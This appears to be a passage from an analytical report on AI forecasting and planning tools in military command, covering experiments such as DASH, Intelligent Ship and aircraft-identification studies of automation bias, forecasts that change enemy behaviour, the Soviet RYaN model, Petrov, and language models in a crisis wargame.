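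Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 per cent is large and the software was many times faster, so good planning software can probably give a crew more usable options than the crew could produce alone in the same time. The quality of the crew's final choice remains unclear, because the published figures compare software's plans with people's plans. They don't include the quality of the plans that officers chose after working with the software, or the time officers spent correcting them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

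Later events have added little evidence about the quality of decisions. In May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force ran MASH, a larger version of the earlier events that combined identifying targets, matching weapons and generating plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an Air Force participant, said his team could complete five or six tasks an hour with the tools, up from one before, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event at which researchers collected data on workload, but gives no scores for decisions made with and without the tools.

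DASH tests plan generation, not prediction. The judges asked whether a plan was workable, and a plan can be workable without a forecast of enemy action. At the river, software of this kind might take less than a minute to produce ten sound ways to move the reserve battalion, but the commander would still need to know whether an attack was likely enough to justify moving it.

### A flawed plan that people kept defending

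The kind of starting point Nguyen liked can also mislead. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a planning game at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a military AI product from Scale AI that was running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

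Donovan's plan looked sensible but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game. Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, in which the first proposal people see pulls their later thinking towards it. Anchoring overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think about a problem themselves before asking software.

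In one exercise, trainee Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The instructor noticed that none of them had mentioned Taiwan, which was also missing from the output of Donovan, an AI tool. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about unprecedented situations because it depends on patterns in past data.

One omission is far too little evidence for that conclusion. The students missed Taiwan too, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The exercise is also some evidence against the anchoring explanation, since the students ended up with a far less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended.

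Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They don't report how often teams without AI cling to a bad first plan. Human staffs do this too, as RAID's human staffs did. The July game is still a useful warning, because at least one team member went on trusting the plan after the team found the error. A rule that a human must review every plan wouldn't have prevented this.

### Britain's Intelligent Ship

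The British defence laboratory Dstl simulated a warship on which about ten AI programs worked with a small command team. Cooke and Tate (2023) summarise the results in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*. Military advisers played the commanding officer and other officers during a mission against an enemy blockade in the English Channel. The programs helped them with navigation, air defence, damage control and other jobs.

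Some of the programs made predictions. Red Mirror was designed to reproduce the enemy's decision making and predict its next move. Its anti-submarine version assumed that a submarine had detected the ship and was either passing through, shadowing, attacking or retiring. It then highlighted where the submarine was likely to be. A planning program predicted the future positions of other vessels and raised an alert when events were moving away from the plan.

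Over five runs, the final evaluation compared programs that each advised their operator separately with programs that exchanged information and worked together. Operators felt less rushed when the programs were networked, and the work may also have been less mentally demanding. But in the planning and transit phases, their situation awareness and general willingness to trust automation seemed to fall. Cooke and Tate suggest that operators may have lost track of the situation because they had handed over the work of building a plan.

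Cooke and Tate also suggest that practice could explain the operators' better awareness in the later runs. The networked runs came first, so the operators had more practice by the time they used the separate programs. Practice is less likely to explain the time pressure, because it should have made the later runs feel calmer and the operators reported the opposite. Cooke and Tate treat all of these results as indications only, because there were so few operators and they never swapped roles.

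In the closest thing to an accuracy test, the developers adapted Red Mirror to predict the Intelligent Ship's own course and renamed it Blue Mirror. It did better than simply assuming that the ship would do whatever it had done most often. However, the ship was obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions, which make any ship predictable, and an enemy captain may break them on purpose. Cooke and Tate report no comparable figure for predictions of the enemy.

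The trials also didn't compare the Intelligent Ship with an ordinary command team. Cooke and Tate judged this impractical because existing crews have years of training on mature equipment, while the advisers had only brief training on prototypes. The difficulty is real, but without a comparison the trials can't show whether the programs improved anyone's decisions. Cooke and Tate recommend measuring results more directly in future.

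Running several programs together also created a new task for the command team, resolving conflicts between them. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke's paper on the whole project, describes how one program might propose a safe course while another proposes turning the ship to give a weapon a clear line of sight. Dstl therefore experimented with further programs to settle such conflicts. Operators also lost trust when they couldn't tell whether a program had no answer or was still calculating. None of the project's experiments used data with the gaps and noise that real sensors produce.

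### What nobody has measured

No published study has measured whether commanders make better decisions when they receive a probability of enemy action hours or days ahead. RAID came closest, but it forecast at most two hours of a battle that both sides knew they were fighting, while the brigade's commander has to decide whether there will be a battle.

On a quiet front most warnings are false, which affects how people learn to treat them. Players in a two-hour wargame never see dozens of false warnings, so these experiments can't show how a tired staff would respond to the next one. They also leave out the harm from acting on false warnings, as when a battalion moves three nights in a row for nothing.

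Researchers haven't tested the effects of forecasts and advice separately. RAID's commanders received both and had to follow the advice. A better experiment would give every commander a normal staff, then add forecasts in some games, recommended plans in some, both in some and neither in the rest. Most games would have to end without an attack. The organisers would also need to judge each decision on what the commander knew at the time, because reinforcing a sector can be right even when no attack follows.

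Such an experiment would take a long time. RAID's organisers ran 20 to 30 games in two weeks. At that rate, 60 pairs of two-hour games would take roughly ten weeks, and games lasting several simulated days would take longer. A headquarters could start with a simpler test by recording its software's forecasts, hiding them from the commander and comparing them with what the enemy later did. That would measure the forecasts' accuracy without putting anybody at risk, though it wouldn't show how commanders would use them.

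Armies have found it easier to measure how much work software saves than whether it improves decisions. In one case, 20 people using software matched a targeting cell of 2,000. Such savings are useful, but a smaller staff can still make bad decisions, and may make them sooner.

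## When do people trust a prediction too much or too little?

People trust a forecast too much when they treat it as more accurate than it is, and too little when they treat it as less accurate. A commander who moves a battalion on a 15 per cent warning isn't necessarily trusting the software too much, since the move can be worthwhile even if most such warnings are false. Trusting too much is called automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when they have evidence that the program does better.

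To tell these errors from good judgement, researchers need a task with a known right answer and enough trials to count mistakes. Enemy attacks are too rare for that, so most of the experiments use other tasks, such as identifying aircraft.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They recorded an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. The table covers AI advice in the easier trials, where participants could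 check it against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9 per cent) | 143 (9.0 per cent) |
| Same error, as a modelled share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4 per cent) | 718 (45.1 per cent) |

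The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and were much better at the task. Many of the civilians may have been guessing, which would produce 50 per cent correct answers, and people who guess have good reason to listen to advice. But a clear difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores.

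Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. This is doubtful because the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change anything. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets did five easier trials each, and about 44 per cent of trials came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table.

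About half of the advice was wrong, and no headquarters would knowingly keep software that inaccurate. Automation bias might be worse with more accurate software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. These errors may matter more for warning software. The system on the quiet front misses one attack in ten, and a staff that watches the river only after a warning would be unprepared for that attack.

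### Why people accept too much

Time pressure is the usual explanation for trusting a prediction too much. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a screen on which AI has highlighted a single building. The software has narrowed the options before the commander compares them. The scenario is plausible, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the civilians in the West Point comparison. In the harder rounds, which had tighter time limits or hid more of the aircraft, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than in easier rounds. The effect is modest, and it is partly sensible to rely more on advice when one can see less.

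Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their probability of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The study measured background by knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

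However, these figures include changes after good advice as well as bad, so 25 per cent isn't a rate of automation bias. In the same experiment, among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This suggests the most knowledgeable participants chose better as well as changing their minds less.

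People also rely more on advice when its source seems reliable. The researchers told participants that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust, and the cadets had no reason to doubt the description. But the advice was right equally often under either description, so describing an adviser as well tested also made its wrong advice more persuasive. A screen that showed "15.3 per cent" might have a similar effect, because the decimal suggests more precision than a handful of past attacks can support.

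Approval can also become routine. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by the organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings. Operators in such a unit can trust the machine too much just by following procedure, even if they aren't unusually trusting themselves.

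Early press reports said operators of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would do little unless commanders also changed that level.

### Soldiers who preferred a human source

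An experiment with Israeli military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two tests with 2,015 participants. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), a separate essay by one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

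Explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader commented on the post that the more detailed version showed three pieces of source data.

This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests, although the participants knew that nobody would die. It is weaker evidence that their caution was a mistake, because the reported measure is willingness to approve strikes, which doesn't show whether approving them would have been right. If the software was less accurate than the intelligence officers, the participants were right to prefer the officers. An explanation that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only when the recommendations are sound.

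The source data let participants examine the current facts behind a recommendation. A forecast display would also have to show how the situation might develop and how uncertain the forecast is. Having officers approve strikes is a poor test of whether they can use that information.

American officers' trust in AI also seems to be conditional. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system at once to find out which ones change people's answers. Trust rose when the AI had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The officers were responding to descriptions, so the results don't show what they would do with a real warning.

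*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review of 370 results from 106 experiments, suggests that combining people with AI can make decisions worse. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. MIT Sloan, Malone's business school, reports that combinations are most promising where people alone outperform AI alone.

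RAID predicted enemy movements more accurately than its human rivals did, so a staff that adjusted such forecasts might well make them worse. But the review's benchmark is strict, and a staff with software could fail it by doing worse than the software alone, even if it did better than a staff without software. A commander who keeps the decision cares mostly about whether the software improves the staff's performance. The review also covers only studies published up to June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, so most of the AI in it is far behind current systems.

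Some published figures for automation bias are much higher. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) says that people in high-stakes settings accept demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time. That is several times the rate that Kahn and colleagues measured, and the paper does not describe a task or any participants. The figure is not a sound basis for planning a headquarters unless the experiment behind it can be found.

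### What the crew of the Vincennes expected to see

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

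The altitude readings suggest a more basic problem than how people weigh a machine's opinion against their own. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They expected an attack, and this seems to have changed what they thought the numbers were.

Expectations can reasonably affect how a crew interprets a reading. An unidentified aircraft should worry a crew more when an attack is likely than on a quiet day. But the likelihood of an attack has no bearing on whether an altitude figure is going up or down.

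A forecast creates this kind of expectation. A drone operator at the river who has read "attack in this sector within 24 hours, 15 per cent" may be quicker to label six blurred vehicles as bridging trucks. If the software then takes in that report, the forecast rises, and the rise looks like independent confirmation. The brigade could reduce this risk by having somebody label the drone images before seeing the forecast, although this would take a few minutes, which the Vincennes crew did not have.

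### How false alarms wear trust down

People can also trust a forecast too little because of their experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that distrust increases after a system fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Warning software on a quiet front will appear to fail constantly, because people notice its false alarms but not the many days on which it was correctly silent.

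If 15 per cent of warnings on the quiet front are right, the chance that the first ten are all false is 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent. One sector would take nearly six months to receive ten warnings, so its staff could go that long without a correct one even when the software is working as designed.

Losing some trust at that point is reasonable. Suppose the staff began 90 per cent sure that the software worked, and thought the only alternative was that its warnings were worthless and right only 1 per cent of the time, the base rate of attacks. After ten false warnings, Bayes' rule reduces that confidence to about 66 per cent. The chance that the next warning is right is then

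0.66 × 0.15 + 0.34 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

This is still twice the 5 per cent threshold for moving the reserve. A staff that ignored the eleventh warning would be wrong to do so, even though its doubts about the software are justified. Some of the ten warnings may also have been false only because the brigade's response deterred the enemy.

Unexplained warnings make the problem worse, because staff can't tell whether a false warning was a reasonable inference that turned out wrong or the result of a fault. Some analysts told Dstl that working with certain AI systems felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". If an officer can see that the same weekly truck convoy triggered ten false warnings, they can correct that fault and keep using the software. Without an explanation, the officer can only trust all the warnings or none of them.

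### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Asking people to record their own estimate before they see a prediction takes little effort. Both aircraft experiments did this, which may be one reason participants accepted so little wrong advice. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice before answering, so the size of the effect is unknown. At the brigade, an intelligence officer could write down "5 per cent" before opening the forecast, then look for evidence that explains the gap between that and the forecast's 15 per cent. But the officer may defend the 5 per cent just because it is written down.

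Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people check the output independently. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful display might therefore list the reports behind the 15 per cent, give a range, and show how many past attacks the software was trained on. It could also warn when current data no longer resemble the training data.

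A rival forecast is useful if it comes from different evidence or a different method. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which similar systems miss the same things. Two models trained on the same war could both give a probability of 15 per cent and share an error. The staff would learn more if the models disagreed, because at least one must then be wrong about something the staff could investigate.

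Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also propose formal dissent, in which officers are assigned to challenge the software's output, but they don't test it. On the quiet front, a dissenter who argued against every warning would be right 85 per cent of the time and could help persuade the staff to dismiss a correct warning. On days without a warning, the same officer should also have to argue that an attack is coming.

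Training on system failures is promising, but the West Point results don't isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short course could make people more credulous, but it compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody learns more. A proper test would assign officers at random to practise with software that sometimes fails, then count both the wrong forecasts they accept and the good ones they reject. If the test counted only the wrong forecasts accepted, officers who rejected every forecast would get the best scores.

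Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want headquarters to be able to work without AI, partly because they believe AI erodes commanders' intuition. Regular exercises with the software switched off also show how accurately the staff forecasts on its own, which is easier to measure than intuition. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the staff is right to overrule the software.

### Pfaff's case against past reliability

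People normally start with software's record when deciding how much to trust it. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that this works for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check the answers and retrain the model. It works less well for predictions of enemy intent and for plans, because nobody can verify them beforehand and people may still disagree about them afterwards. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and one that relied on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

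Pfaff, who directs research at the U.S. Army War College, also thinks reliability itself can be dangerous. Drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that people pay closer attention to systems that often fail. As a system improves, its users watch it less and lose the skills they would need to take over.

His alternative is "fit", meaning how well the whole combination of people, software, data and procedures suits the environment in which it has to work. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes measures under three headings:

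- **Representation:** whether the display shows relevant facts accurately, in useful detail and with their uncertainty.
- **Inference:** whether the explanations are plausible and consistent, and account for the evidence better than their rivals do.
- **Output and adaptation:** whether decisions are timely and suited to the purpose, and whether people and software improve after seeing the results.

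Staffs would score these measures in every decision cycle and watch how the scores change. To judge plausibility, they would compare competing hypotheses, much as U.S. Army analysts already do, and include the possibility that nothing unusual is happening.

Judging a prediction by its fit can reveal failures that an accuracy score would miss, such as a good forecast that reaches the commander too late. But Pfaff is too pessimistic about reliability, because a staff can check the calibration of 24-hour attack forecasts once it has hundreds of them. His argument is stronger for judgements about intent, which may never produce a clear event, and for fronts with too few attacks to test the forecasts. Some of the measures he suggests are also reliability scores, such as counts of false alarms and missed cases in anomaly detection.

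Pfaff wants systems to have "cognitive resonance", a term he borrows for the match between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This standard could favour predictions that confirm mistaken expectations. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack, so software that warned of one would have matched their expectations. Pfaff recognises that judging output by experience can reinforce people's biases, but he doesn't explain how a staff would tell useful resonance from output that only confirms what they already believe.

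Pfaff acknowledges that other parts of fit remain hard to measure. A staff can fully assess a decision only after carrying it out. Each commander has their own threshold for when a forecast is good enough to act on. The environment also changes while the system is operating, so a rising score could mean that the staff is improving or that the enemy has become easier to predict.

Pfaff argues that a system only has to be good enough, which he defines as better than its competitors. He compares it to a predator, which can survive without catching everything it chases. But a predator can hunt again after a failure, while the brigade may lose the river the first time it fails to anticipate an attack.

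## Can acting on a prediction change or create the threat?

A brigade that acts on a forecast of an attack may change what the enemy does. If it moves its reserve battalion to a river where it expects the enemy to cross, the enemy may see the battalion and call off the crossing, which makes a good warning look false. This is known as a self-defeating prediction. The enemy may instead mistake the battalion for an invasion force and attack first. The warning then looks true, although the brigade's own response caused the attack, and this is known as a self-fulfilling prediction.

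### When a good warning looks false

Suppose the brigade's software issues 100 warnings, and the enemy really intends to attack in 15 of those cases. The brigade reinforces every time and deters 10 of the 15 attacks. The staff sees only five attacks, so the software appears to be right 5 per cent of the time.

This record makes reinforcing look pointless. In the earlier example, moving the battalion costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 if the enemy attacks. By the staff's count, 100 moves cost 100 units and prevented losses of 100 from five attacks, so the brigade only broke even. The moves actually prevented losses of 300, because they also kept ten other attacks from happening. A commander who stops reinforcing because of this record will face 15 attacks after the next 100 warnings.

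Trust in the software also falls faster, because the chance that the first ten warnings all look false rises from about 20 per cent to about 60 per cent.

The staff can't easily correct the error, because the ten attacks the enemy called off look the same as the 85 it never planned. A much worse system, whose warnings were right 5 per cent of the time and deterred nobody, would leave the same record. The software's supplier could also claim that the brigade had deterred most of the 95 predicted attacks that didn't happen, and the staff would struggle to prove otherwise. Some of the deterred attacks may have moved to another sector, where they would count as attacks the software missed.

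Retraining builds the same error into the model. In the earlier calculation, the enemy was planning a crossing on 30 of the 125 occasions (24 per cent) when a drone saw bridging trucks. If the brigade reinforces after each sighting and deters 20 of those crossings, the record will contain only ten. A model retrained on that record will estimate the chance of a crossing after a sighting at 8 per cent.

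If the headquarters has set the software to suppress alerts below 20 per cent, the next sighting of trucks will not trigger one. The brigade will stay where it is, and the enemy will cross. Later retraining will raise the estimate again, but only because the brigade has suffered attacks it used to deter.

Both figures can be correct. The probability of a crossing is 24 per cent if the brigade does nothing and 8 per cent if it reinforces. The commander needs both, because the difference between them is the deterrent effect of reinforcing. If a screen shows only one figure and not the brigade response it is based on, the commander has to guess which response that is.

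### When the response provokes an attack

Suppose that neither side plans to attack, and that the enemy's headquarters uses the same kind of software with the same numbers. The brigade moves its reserve to the river as a precaution. From the other bank this looks like preparation for a crossing, so the enemy's estimate of a brigade attack rises from 5 to 24 per cent. The enemy brings up its bridging trucks in case it has to counter-attack, and orders radio silence. The brigade's estimate of an enemy attack rises to 24 per cent when it sees the trucks and to 39 per cent when the radios go quiet. Each side's precautions have now given the other's staff evidence for its original fear.

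The brigade's error is in the figure for how often trucks move forward when no crossing is planned. The 10 per cent used in the earlier calculation came from periods when the enemy had nothing to react to. If a frightened enemy would bring its trucks forward half the time without planning a crossing, the correct estimate after seeing them is

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.06

so the trucks are hardly evidence of an attack at all. The software can make this correction only if it has data on the brigade's own movements and on how the enemy has responded to them.

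The effects of deterrence and provocation can also offset each other in the record. The table uses the same 100 warnings, 15 of them true, to show what the staff would see.

| Effect of reinforcing | Attacks deterred | Attacks provoked | Attacks seen | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 per cent |
| Deters only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 per cent |
| Provokes only | 0 | 10 | 25 | 25 per cent |
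| Deters and provokes | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 per cent |

In the last row, software that put the chance of attack at 15 per cent each time would score perfectly on a calibration test, even though the brigade would have provoked ten of the 15 attacks itself.

### Repairing the record

The easiest remedy is to save every forecast, with a note of what the brigade did next. Some warnings will arrive when the reserve is busy elsewhere, so the brigade can see what the enemy does when nobody responds. If attacks follow 15 per cent of the warnings that drew no response and 5 per cent of those that led to reinforcement, reinforcement is probably deterring the enemy.

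The comparison isn't entirely fair, because commanders tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing. Choosing at random which warnings to ignore would solve that problem. But if the brigade ignored 20 of the 100, it could expect three attacks on an unreinforced sector, losing 60 units to save 20. Even then, a system that was right only 5 per cent of the time would have about an 8 per cent chance of being right on three or more of the 20 warnings. No commander should risk soldiers' lives for such weak evidence. But a commander could reasonably choose at random between responses that seem equally good, such as moving the battalion openly or under cover of darkness.

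Checking for preparations as well as attacks is more promising. In the earlier example, the enemy stacked ammunition near the bank before 80 per cent of attacks and on 10 per cent of other days. A drone sent after each of the 100 warnings would find ammunition about 20.5 times on average. If n is the number of attacks the enemy planned, then

0.8n + 0.1(100 − n) = 20.5

which gives n = 15. The staff can therefore estimate how many attacks the enemy planned, although it saw only five. The drone has to fly before the battalion moves, because an enemy that sees reinforcements may stack ammunition to defend itself. The 80 and 10 per cent also have to come from evidence that the brigade's responses haven't distorted, such as captured orders.

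People ordered to find preparations for an attack may also interpret ambiguous signs as evidence of them, as Soviet intelligence services did in the 1980s.

### The KGB's model of an American attack

The main American account of the Soviet system is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the United States declassified in 2015. The Board, a group of independent advisers to the president, calls the system VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", though historians usually write RYaN.

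According to the Board, the KGB (the Soviet security service) developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It was meant to warn when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

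The model set American power at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70 for a margin of safety. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. However, the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently had no connection to military operational plans.

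The reading of 45 may have been a fair measure of Soviet weakness. American simulations of a surprise attack suggested that the surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their wartime plans required. But the model measured relative strength, and its designers had assumed that a much stronger United States might attack. A lower reading couldn't test that assumption, and neither could past cases, because no country had ever launched a first strike against another nuclear power.

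In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for war and made finding evidence of a coming nuclear attack their top priority. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes East German secret police files that include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. One was activity in the White House car park, much like the car-park alerts that U.S. Northern Command tested in 2021.

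A list that long almost guarantees false alarms. If each indicator independently had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given month for innocent reasons, at least one would appear in 95 per cent of months.

The collection system also rewarded alarming reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report such information even when they doubted it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives examples from March 1984. The London station sent Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list. Moscow singled out the blood-donor report for praise.

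The Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear produced more reports and the reports increased their fear. Headquarters had tried to collect the missing evidence by requiring a report every two weeks from February 1983, even when there was nothing new. London often failed to send these reports, so Moscow received the blood-donor story but not a reliable record of the weeks when nothing had happened.

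### How close was war in 1983?

The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Board reported that air units stopped ordinary flying from 4 to 10 November and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. It concluded that some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO attack, but acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation and that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge.

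In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project at the time and could not have raised the alarm. Barely a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Officials were still arguing about the indicators and did not complete the list of 292 until 1986. The East German spy chief, Markus Wolf, later called the project a "burdensome waste of time". Miles found no evidence in Warsaw Pact archives that leaders mistook the exercise for cover for an attack or considered striking first. He traces most of the case that war nearly broke out to Gordievsky's recollections.

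Newer evidence concerns the forces more than the leaders. In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, republished documents that the State Department had removed from an official history. In one, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of U.S. Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, reports that the alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". By 1989 he believed the exercise could have ended in disaster. According to War on the Rocks, he had changed his mind because of Gordievsky's account of a KGB telegram, and had no new information about what Soviet forces did.

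The alert was real, and it was dangerous whatever the Politburo thought. But there is little evidence that the computer model caused it. The model's reading of 45 came in 1984, and the newspaper and blood-donor reports reached Moscow four months after the exercise. VRYAN therefore illustrates well how collecting evidence for a prediction can seem to confirm it, but it is a poor example of software almost starting a war.

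The exercise also shows how a precaution could have made matters worse. Perroots saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level. If he had recommended raising it, Soviet officers looking for signs of an attack would have seen real aircraft preparing for war. Two senior CIA officials later wrote that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences", according to the National Security Archive. The Board thought the officers in charge had been right to do nothing, but had relied on instinct because nobody had told them how frightened the Soviet leaders might be.

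The Board wanted analysts to weigh each explanation of an enemy's behaviour by how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda. But if it was sincere and the United States ignored it, a provocative exercise might have set off the Soviet warning system. The staff at the river could apply the same test to the possibility that the enemy is moving its trucks because it is afraid.

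### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a command centre near Moscow, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system registered as rocket exhaust.

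The satellite warning apparently showed missiles already in the air, so other sensors could check it. By the Board's figures, satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and ground radars gave about 13, so radar could have confirmed or contradicted the launches about 17 minutes after the satellite warning. After half an hour, it would have been clear whether any missiles had arrived. VRYAN's reading of 45 could not be tested this way, because another month without an attack would have been consistent with almost any estimate of the danger.

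A forecast can make an officer more or less likely to believe an alarm by changing what the officer expects. Petrov correctly rejected his system's report because it did not match how he expected a war to begin, but the crew of the Vincennes let an expectation distort their readings and reached the wrong conclusion. Suppose an alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by 100. An officer who put the chance of an attack at one in a million before the alarm should now put it at about one in 10,000. An officer who believed a forecast of 1 per cent should now put it at about 50 per cent. If Petrov had believed the KGB's warnings, he might have found the same report of five missiles far more convincing.

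### What language models did in a crisis game

Software that recommends how to respond could also affect whether a crisis escalates. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. All three models are long out of date, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

The game was set in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Players first advised the American president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. But in the first move, all three models had a stronger preference than the experts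 for holding fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. The game had no correct answer, so a difference from the experts wasn't necessarily a mistake.

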